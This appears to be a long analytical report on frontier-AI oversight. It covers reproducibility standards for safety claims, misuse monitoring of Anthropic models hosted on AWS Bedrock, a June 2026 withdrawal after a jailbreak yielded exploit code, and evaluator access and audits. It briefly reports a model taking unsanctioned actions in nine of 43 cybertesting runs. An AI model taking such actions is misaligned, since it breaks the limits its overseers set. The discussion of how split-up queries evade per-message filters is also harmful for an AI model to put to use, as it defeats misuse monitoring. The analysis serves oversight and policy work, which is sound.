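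In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to set stricter rules for papers that use test results to argue that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or ready for release. Authors would list each such claim and state which model version, environment, filters and graders they used, and how uncertain the results are. The strength of the claim would depend on what they let others see.

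| Level of disclosure | What the authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for rerunning the test | A full empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Sensitive material, privately, with a confidential panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | An explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, not a claim that the model is below a threshold |

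The proposal for a confidential panel deals sensibly with the objection that some tests are too dangerous to publish. A lab could keep a set of bioweapons questions secret and still have experts examine it. If the lab refused that review, it could mention the result but not base a safety conclusion on it. At first, the panel would have five to seven members and review at most five papers per conference cycle.

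The proposal's main weakness is that a conference has no power over system cards and risk reports, which labs publish themselves and where they make most of their release claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that labs also want the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of research papers, but labs already release models without submitting the system card to a conference. The standard would probably do more good if regulators or outside evaluators applied it to system cards.

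The public level requires a model version and instructions for rerunning the test, but it does not require the lab to keep the model available. A lab could publish everything on the list and retire the model 60 days later, leaving readers with instructions they cannot follow. To address this, labs could promise to rerun published safety tests on the stored weights at a qualified reviewer's request for a fixed period after retirement. Anthropic already keeps the weights, so it would mainly have to preserve the rest of the tested system and set aside some computing time.

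## Misuse monitoring when a model runs on another company's cloud

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the request goes to machines controlled by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. Anthropic promises to watch for misuse of its models, but AWS no longer passes it any prompts or answers from Bedrock. For its most capable models, Anthropic relies on AWS to store and review the traffic.

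### What happens to a request on Bedrock

AWS's *Data retention* and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describe how the company handles requests to Anthropic's Fable models, its most capable models on general release:

1. AWS checks the customer's data settings. If the customer has not agreed to storage and human review, Bedrock returns an error and the model never receives the prompt.
2. Automated filters check the traffic. Fable 5 comes with Anthropic's classifiers, and Bedrock has checks of its own, including one for images of child sexual abuse. AWS doesn't specify which company's classifiers flag Fable traffic for review.
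3. The model answers, and AWS stores the prompt and answer for up to 30 days in the region where it processed them.
4. Software searches the stored traffic for signs of abuse, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers have flagged.
5. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account holder for an explanation. It may suspend access to a model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply.

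The account holder is often a business with many users of its own. AWS can suspend the business's account, but it may need the business's help to find the person who sent the prompts. Anthropic has even less information, because it would have to hear about the misuse from AWS or the customer.

### Why some misuse shows only in stored traffic

A filter that reads one exchange at a time can miss someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes a person without expert training would need dozens of queries, over weeks or months, to get serious help with a biological or chemical weapon. AWS gave a similar reason for storing Fable traffic. Its launch announcement, which TomAnthony quoted in the forum discussion *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, mentions patterns of misuse "not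 visible from a single exchange".

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of an attacker's messages and 1% of an ordinary user's. A single flag means little, because over 40 messages about a third of ordinary users would get at least one. If a reviewer looks only at accounts with three or more flags, the chance that an account qualifies is

P = 1 − Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1 and 2

where n is the number of messages, q is the chance of a flag on each, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from n. With 40 messages, P is about 78% for the attacker and 0.75% for the ordinary user. (This treats flags as independent, which real ones are unlikely to be.)

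This example alone doesn't justify storing prompts, because a company could count flags without keeping the text. But a reviewer needs the text to tell a security researcher from a criminal. The text also lets the company search old traffic after it learns of a new jailbreak, and run the slower checks that Anthropic's monitoring plan describes. Anthropic's report adds that offline monitoring can show which jailbreaks people are using. In one test, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

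Thirty days is short for a project that takes months. If the attacker in the example spread the 40 messages evenly over four months, the chance of getting three flags in any one 30-day period would be only about 7%. An attacker could also divide the work between Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own API. Unless the companies share what they find, each would see only part of the work.

### What Anthropic's policy says about hosts

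Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, required the company to document its safeguards for models "deployed in a third-party partner's environment". Anthropic put this clause in both its rules on misuse and its rules on protecting the weights.

Outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had met this requirement properly. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic gave at least an outline of the evidence for every other requirement on misuse. For this one, it said only that it had documented its compliance internally and was keeping the details confidential.

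Anthropic probably removed the clause in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy, and version 3.4 of 8 July still lacks it. Anthropic still promises classifiers at least as robust as its first set, access controls and continued testing for jailbreaks, with no exception for models hosted by other companies. Its risk reports must also describe the safeguards on each model they cover. But when AWS took over the review of Fable traffic, the policy did not require Anthropic to explain separately how its safeguards would work on AWS.

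### How the rules on Bedrock changed in 2026

For earlier Claude models, Bedrock kept prompts and answers inside AWS, and Anthropic never received them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* says Bedrock passed many customers' legal and security reviews because of this guarantee.

Anthropic had been considering longer data storage for some time, and by April 2026 it had finished an internal report on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards. When Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, launched on 9 June, customers could use them on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their data with Anthropic. The company would keep the data for 30 days, and its staff could review it.

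Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out that AWS told customers their data would leave AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic said on its support page that the data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. Farris suggested that both statements could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read data stored on AWS machines. Customers could not tell from the companies' statements whether this was happening.

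Access ended on 12 June for an unrelated reason and returned in July. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme that lets eligible businesses keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage. By late October, AWS had stopped sharing Fable traffic with Anthropic and was doing the human review itself. It kept those terms for Fable 5.2 in November.

| Model or customer on Bedrock | What AWS stores | Who may review it |
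|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, released before Fable 5 | No prompts or answers | Nobody |
| Fable 5 at launch in June | All traffic, for 30 days | Anthropic |
| Fable models by November | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS |
| Fable customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Nothing until 31 December 2026, then all traffic for up to 30 days | Nobody until then |
| OpenAI's closed models | Only traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | AWS describes automated checks only |

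The exception for eligible businesses is a form of zero data retention, in which a host or lab stores no prompts or outputs after answering. Until the end of 2026, AWS can filter these customers' requests as they arrive but has no stored text to search later. From January 2027, it plans to let them choose where their data is stored and hold the encryption keys. It has also become less clear who decides which customers qualify. In October, AWS told customers that Anthropic managed eligibility for zero retention, but it later told them to ask their AWS account team.

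AWS's rule for OpenAI's closed models protects privacy better because AWS does not store ordinary traffic. A reviewer could still count flags. But if an attacker's early questions seemed harmless, AWS would have no copy of them to examine once a later one looked suspicious. Eligible customers can ask AWS for full zero retention on these models too.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June

Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and is a major investor in the company, reported the flaw that led to Fable 5's withdrawal. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

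Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. An Anthropic source said that on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from access even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and asked AWS to do the same. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

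Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

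The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that AWS, Google and Microsoft followed soon after. Mythos 5 came back in stages, starting with some US organisations. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce.

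The episode is some evidence that a lab can still stop a dangerous model on a host's platform, since AWS cut off access within hours. It also showed that a host can be a useful outside tester. But Amazon took its findings to the government while selling access to the model and owning part of the company that made it. Labs that want hosts to report flaws freely may have to accept that they can't control who receives those reports.

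### Google's and Microsoft's platforms

From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied the 30-day rule to every platform that offered a covered model (one at Mythos's level of capability). Anthropic named Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. A Fable customer therefore could not have avoided the storage requirement by switching clouds.

The later arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will also cover Google's and Microsoft's platforms, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. AWS promises that only its own staff review stored traffic, but that promise applies only to Bedrock. Google and Microsoft customers can't assume that only their cloud provider's staff review their traffic, or that Anthropic receives as little information as it does from AWS.

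Anthropic and AWS also describe the length of storage differently. Anthropic's page on covered models set a minimum of 30 days, while AWS promises a maximum of 30. The difference matters to a company investigating misuse because a host could delete data on day 20 and keep AWS's promise but not Anthropic's.

### Customers' objections and the case for storage

Many businesses had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the companies that make the models. Farris argued that the June terms removed this benefit. Anthropic became a sub-processor, a company that a supplier uses to handle its customers' personal data, so customers had to amend contracts, update their records and recheck their legal basis for sending the data. One healthcare customer on Reddit had the agreement with AWS that US law requires for patient data but didn't know whether Anthropic would sign one. A commenter in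 Germany said the terms would prevent their company from using the model.

Farris also warned about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Amazon is an American company too, so this is a weaker objection to sharing data with Anthropic in particular. It is still an objection to either company storing prompts, since neither can hand over prompts it never kept.

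AWS's rollout made matters worse. It released the data-sharing setting with the models, without warning security teams. Anyone with a suitable key could turn the setting on for a whole account with one command, and the teams' usual monitoring tools could miss the change because Bedrock recorded it in a different log. AWS had designed a control that would let companies forbid sharing, but according to Farris, it hadn't published the instructions at launch.

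Anthropic wanted the data for safety reviews, and says it deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. It then decided to offer the alternative because of talks with more than 100 business customers. The Stack reported that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can decide where to store it. The CX Today headline, which describes this as dropping the requirement, therefore goes too far. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

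Storing data on the customer's side, or having the host review it, addresses most complaints about sharing data with a new company. The added risk is probably small for a bank or hospital that Anthropic or AWS has vetted. It is larger for accounts that anyone can open, whose data is still stored. But vetting a company doesn't protect against someone who steals its access key. Anthropic's 2025 report lists this as a way around its safeguards and says Anthropic pays vendors to look for leaked keys.

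Anthropic's new scheme sends alerts to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This could work well against a rogue employee or a thief if the customer has staff to follow up, but it would do little if the customer's own management were behind the misuse.

### What the lab can check once the host does the monitoring

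Anthropic can still test the filters on Bedrock from outside. It could open an ordinary account, send prompts that its classifiers should block, and compare the results with those from its own API. The 2025 safeguards report mentions ongoing tests of whether safeguards perform consistently across products. Comparing results in this way would also show whether a host was serving a different version of the model. Outsiders have measured that separate problem mainly for open-weight models.

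The later stages are harder to test. Anthropic could simulate an attack over several weeks to see whether AWS notices a pattern spread over many exchanges. If AWS did nothing, Anthropic would know that the monitoring had missed one case, but would need AWS's help to find out why. If AWS suspended the account, Anthropic would still know little about whether the monitoring would catch slower or better-disguised attacks. AWS would have to agree to such tests and keep them secret from its reviewers.

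Anthropic cannot measure how much real misuse gets through. In its 2025 report, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would usually be available on no more than one day in five to ten, and it relied partly on offline monitoring to notice if the prediction was wrong. If a new jailbreak spreads mainly among Bedrock customers, Anthropic now needs AWS to find it. AWS promises not to share customers' content, but it could still send Anthropic the number of flagged accounts, the time its staff take to respond, or a description of a new technique with the customer's details removed. Neither of AWS's pages mentions such reports.

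Anthropic made human review a condition of offering the Fable models on Bedrock, so it presumably has some say in how AWS carries it out, but outsiders don't know how much. One of AWS's two pages limits human review by AWS staff to flagged traffic, while the other allows it for any request to a Fable model. Anthropic can fairly say "We monitor for misuse" about its own platform, but on Bedrock it would be more accurate to say that Anthropic requires AWS to monitor. Anthropic has published no evidence of how well AWS does this.

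### Whether a host could take the weights

A host's machines have to use the model's weights to answer requests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models and could benefit from studying a competitor's.

Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to protect strongly against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". Critics have argued that this has to cover such teams at the cloud companies themselves. They reason that a team with an executive's backing could get physical access to a machine running Claude and copy the weights from its memory, and that Anthropic was breaking its own policy if it couldn't prevent this. They didn't claim that any cloud company had tried.

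Anthropic staff replied that the policy excludes such people. Version 2.2 had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the promise, defining them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Some data-centre workers fit that description. Staff added that security specialists often count contractors and partners as insiders. They also said that the company protects its models to the same standard on every cloud.

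The critics' reading fits the text better. The policy attaches its definition of insiders to the words "internal employees", which hardly suggests another company's staff. The definition also depends on what "access" means. If it means permission to handle the weights, most cloud workers don't have it, so they are not sophisticated insiders and the promise covers them. If it means the ability to reach the machines, the exclusion covers many more people than a reader would expect. Anthropic staff leaned towards the first meaning during the argument, which weakened their reply.

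The practical risk of a cloud company stealing from a customer is probably low, because a company caught doing so could lose its business customers' trust and face criminal charges. AWS also describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access", a design meant to keep AWS staff out of customers' data, with exceptions for abuse review. The critics doubt that such designs would stop a skilled team that could tamper with the hardware.

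Version 3.4 no longer lists attackers this way. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the earlier protections, so the disagreement over what they covered still matters. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone. In the same passage, it suggests that companies under a credible shared safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, that would relax the protection the critics asked for.

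### The Pentagon's objection to the lab's influence

When a model runs on a commercial cloud, safety depends partly on whether the lab can update filters and withdraw the model. The Pentagon treated this kind of influence as a danger when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it believes could threaten national security.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk,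 as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

In the June withdrawal, Anthropic and its hosts switched off a model for every user in one evening. Although the government itself had caused the withdrawal, a military customer that had built Claude into its operations might worry about a private company having that power during a conflict.

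One solution would be to run a fixed copy on a government network that Anthropic cannot reach. The Pentagon would then know that the model could not change or disappear without its consent. But Anthropic couldn't review the traffic, tell whether the government was keeping to any agreed limits, or add a classifier after someone found a new jailbreak. This is an extreme case of the partner's environment that the 2025 clause described.

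The courts have not settled the matter. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost in September, but that ruling still stood in mid-November. If it stands, labs that want government work will have a reason to give up some of the control their safety commitments depend on.

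## How outside evaluators get access to models and how they lose it

A lab's promise of outside review depends on finding an evaluator who has the right skills, funding, and the lab's permission to examine its models. The lab controls that permission and often lets the evaluator use its models for free. If it withdraws either, the evaluator may be unable to check the lab's claims.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why labs want such checks. Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It lets evaluators see this material and has them publish evidence and conclusions. Readers have to trust the evaluator, so they need to know how much of the material it saw.

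### What each level of access can show

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three broad levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the development documents. In practice, labs mix these levels, so an evaluator may be allowed to read confidential documents but have no access to the weights.

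| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Send prompts as a customer would | How the product behaves with its safeguards on |
| API without filters | Send prompts that the classifiers would block | What the model does once someone gets past the filters |
| Model without refusal training | Test a version that does not turn down harmful requests | What the model is able to do |
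| Reasoning traces | Read what the model writes to itself before answering | Whether it noticed the test, cheated, or considered something its answer leaves out |
| Internal documents | Read test records, incident reports and risk assessments | Whether the lab's evidence supports its claims |
| Weights | Train the model further and study its internal activity | Whether it has abilities that prompting did not bring out |

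A simple formula shows why the first three levels can give very different scores on the same dangerous task:

observed success = (1 − f) × (1 − r) × k

Here f is the share of requests that the filters block, r is the share of the remaining requests that the model refuses, and k is the share of tasks it can complete when it tries. Suppose f is 90%, r is 80% and k is 60%. An evaluator using the public API would see the model succeed 1.2% of the time. Without filters the figure would be 12%, and without refusals it would be 60%. (This assumes that the safeguards work equally well on easy and hard tasks.)

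An evaluator who sees only the 1.2% can't tell a capable model with strong safeguards from a weak model with none. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. An evaluator with public access could look for a jailbreak, and finding one would show that the model is capable, though failing to find one would show much less.

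The UK AI Security Institute had access to Claude Mythos 5 without its usual filters when it tested the model's hacking skills in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute would probably not have seen this behaviour with the filters on.

Evaluators can learn things from internal documents that they can't learn by prompting a model, such as how a lab uses the model internally or how many incidents the lab has had. But they have to rely on the lab's records being complete. For example, an evaluator who had received only the results of Anthropic's first search for break-ins would not have known about the January incident.

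### What labs have granted

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. METR worked with OpenAI or Anthropic on 12 of them, most recently on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It wrote the other three, on models from DeepSeek or Qwen, without the developer's involvement. Both are Chinese developers that publish weights. The list marks the 12 as partnerships but doesn't specify how much access METR had.

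Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed whether the companies could lose control of AI agents used internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

A company could also leave the exercise without METR announcing it. This probably made it easier to recruit four competing companies, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and dropped out after seeing its results. METR acknowledged that its relationships with the labs influenced some of its choices.

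Anthropic went further in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The company began giving METR this access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company cannot veto publication. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI began a pilot with four outside groups in November, on terms that looked narrower than its chief executive had promised.

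### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under several sets of terms, and together the reviews show how much the terms matter.

The METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They had started before the October announcement and did not have the access it describes. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

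Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

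This makes the agreement much less reassuring. A safety argument based on limited capability stops holding as models improve, and a method that can't detect a rise in risk won't show when that happens. The reviewers also could not establish whether the lab's safeguards worked in practice, because they did only a lightweight review of one document, ran no tests of their own, and did not inspect the underlying records.

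Even this modest access changed METR's view. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On 5 November, METR published two more pieces based on much deeper access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data.

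METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the same access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they could help rival developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

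| Review | What METR received | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| AI research acceleration, November | A private report and extensive internal data | Could redact unpublished information, and removed most of the most informative evidence |

The reviewers in November learned more, but readers could check less of their reasoning. This trade-off will probably recur, since deeper access exposes an evaluator to more material that a lab wants to keep secret. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Without that right, readers could have mistaken a heavily edited report for a complete one. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

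A lab's veto over publication also affects trust, even if the lab never uses it. Readers see only the reviews the lab has allowed, so a run of mildly critical ones can't show whether it would allow a damning one. However, METR had already published an unfavourable review of an earlier risk report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

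### Who can trigger a review

Anthropic's current policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model above a high capability threshold and the public version omits important information. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy also authorised the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent interests other than the shareholders', to request a review. The Trust also gained the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

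The Trust's approval makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient reviewer. But the Trust needs to know about a problem before it can ask for a review, and it relies on the company's briefings for much of that information. The policy gives regulators, evaluators and the public no power to demand a review.

Anthropic also makes the first judgement on whether each compulsory condition is met. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold show that experts with the same data can disagree about whether a model has reached a given level. A cautious company could order a review whenever the judgement was close, and Anthropic has commissioned reviews that its policy may not have required. But it issued four versions of that policy between February and May 2026, and although one strengthened outside review, a later version could just as easily weaken it.

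### How access ends

A lab can end access through routine business decisions. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 in June, for example, researchers could no longer test it through the standard API. A lab can also let a special access arrangement lapse, or decline to offer one for the next model, without breaking any promise to the evaluator.

Evaluators may lose access for security reasons that have little to do with them. After the break-ins in Irregular's environments, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, including those by partners that had made no mistake. Anyone studying Fable 5 through its public API also lost access for almost three weeks because of the export order in June.

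Competition between labs can also end access. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access (*Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*). Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and the company said OpenAI's technical staff had violated those terms by using its coding tools before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that labs routinely test one another's models to measure progress and improve safety.

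Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but it did not explain to *Wired* how this would work under the restriction. The exception was sensible but may be hard to apply, because the lab granting access has to judge why a rival wants it. A rival that tests how Claude responds to prompts about self-harm also learns how good Claude's answers are, and can use that knowledge to improve its own product.

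Government institutes can lose their role while keeping their access to models. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and made voluntary testing agreements with labs. In 2025, the US government refocused the centre on national security, and its tasks now include looking for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in AI systems made by US adversaries.

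That change did not by itself stop the centre from testing American models, but it could affect what the centre tests for. If an institute stopped studying whether models might escape human control, a lab could still truthfully say that the government had tested its model, and few readers would notice that the tests no longer covered that risk. A smaller budget could have the same result. Unlike private evaluators, governments do not need a lab's money, but under voluntary agreements the lab can still refuse them access.

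### Proposals for auditing and secure access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system closer to financial auditing. An auditor would use confidential information to verify a lab's claims and judge the lab's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

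They define four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still take much of what the company tells them on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for all developers of frontier models.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and looks at risks across the whole company. They want the leading labs to reach it soon.
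- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would let auditors take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally possible yet.

By these descriptions, METR's October review relied heavily on Anthropic's word, while its November assessment probably came closer to AAL-2. Publishing the level of each review would have made that difference clear to readers who saw only that METR had twice agreed with Anthropic about risk.

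Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse automatically if one of them fails. This would help with models that change after testing, provided someone detects the change. For secret material, they suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. That would partly solve the problem with METR's November assessment, because someone with power over the company's management could read the missing evidence.

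Hurel and colleagues start from labs' concerns about giving outsiders access. After workshops with evaluators, labs and security specialists, they identified seven risks, including theft of the weights, tampering with the model, stolen login details, accidental leaks, and access that continues after a test is over. They rate the severity of each risk for six types of access, from sending prompts to using the lab's computing infrastructure. Instead of turning an evaluator away, a lab could use these ratings to grant access that ends on a fixed date, or to allow more access where the risk is low.

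The report also proposes common names for access levels, shared security standards, and regular revision as threats change. Common names would be useful on their own, since "partnership" and "employee-like access" can mean different things at different labs. Google supported the project and labs took part in the workshops, which may help explain the emphasis on protecting labs' property. The report came out two months before the Irregular incidents became public, and none of its seven categories specifically covers a tested model attacking outsiders.

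The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are labs, gives outside assessors a more limited role. As Hurel and colleagues describe it, assessors complement a lab's internal process by confirming that its tests are sound, testing its safety claims with independent methods, or adding skills and staff that it lacks. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues want would also choose the criteria, so they could find fault with a lab that had passed all its own tests.

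Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science is ready for it. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but labs do not make standard claims about loss of control, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. A lab may also have trained its model to do well on the alignment tests without making it safer. Cotra wants labs to publish the evidence so that many researchers can debate it and develop better standards.

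METR's November assessment supports Cotra's argument, because METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to interpret the evidence. More readers might have found an explanation that both teams had missed. But publication can't fully replace confidential review, because some evidence would help an attacker. An evaluator with access to the unpublished evidence can at least warn the public if it looks worse than what was published.

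### Secrecy, independence and who pays

Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which lab's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. These measures address many of a lab's worries about careless talk, but they don't protect against a skilled attacker who targets an evaluator's computers. They also mean that fewer colleagues can check the work.

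Anthropic's reason for its November redactions is harder to assess. If a technique would help rivals build powerful AI faster, hiding it may make the world safer, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders cannot tell how much text the company removed for each reason. A third party such as the Trust could read the redacted passages and report whether the company's explanation is accurate.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client company would generally have a conflict of interest. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators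 to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

METR found serious faults in both of the Anthropic risk reports it reviewed in 2026, which is evidence against the idea that friendship has made it uncritical. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because unlike a bank supervisor it has no legal power over the lab. It can publish a warning, but the lab decides what to do.

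Evaluators can also have financial ties to labs. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. How much the free tokens are worth to an evaluator depends on how rare a misbehaviour it wants to rule out. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, an evaluator therefore needs about 3/p runs without misbehaviour. After 43 such runs, the evaluator still could not rule out a rate of almost 7%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs.

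If each run cost $10, those 30,000 runs would cost $300,000. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the organisation was seeking about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. Testing a single claim about one model could therefore use 6% of an area's budget. If a lab stopped supplying free tokens, METR could still run tests on the public API, but it could afford to rule out much less.

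Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that works in the company's offices, on its equipment and with its tokens depends on it to some extent. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less reliant on the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms, so that labs can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms. More simply, a lab could commit to a fixed supply of tokens for a year or more that it could not withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

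## Laws and contracts that govern outsourced safety work

A lab generally still owes a safety measure when a supplier fails. The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all place their duties on the company that develops the model. None has a general rule for supplier failure, but none excuses the developer because a contractor, host or toolmaker failed. The two American laws mostly hold a lab to what it wrote in its own framework, so a lab that promised little there has few duties under them.

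### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is optional, but labs that sign it use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

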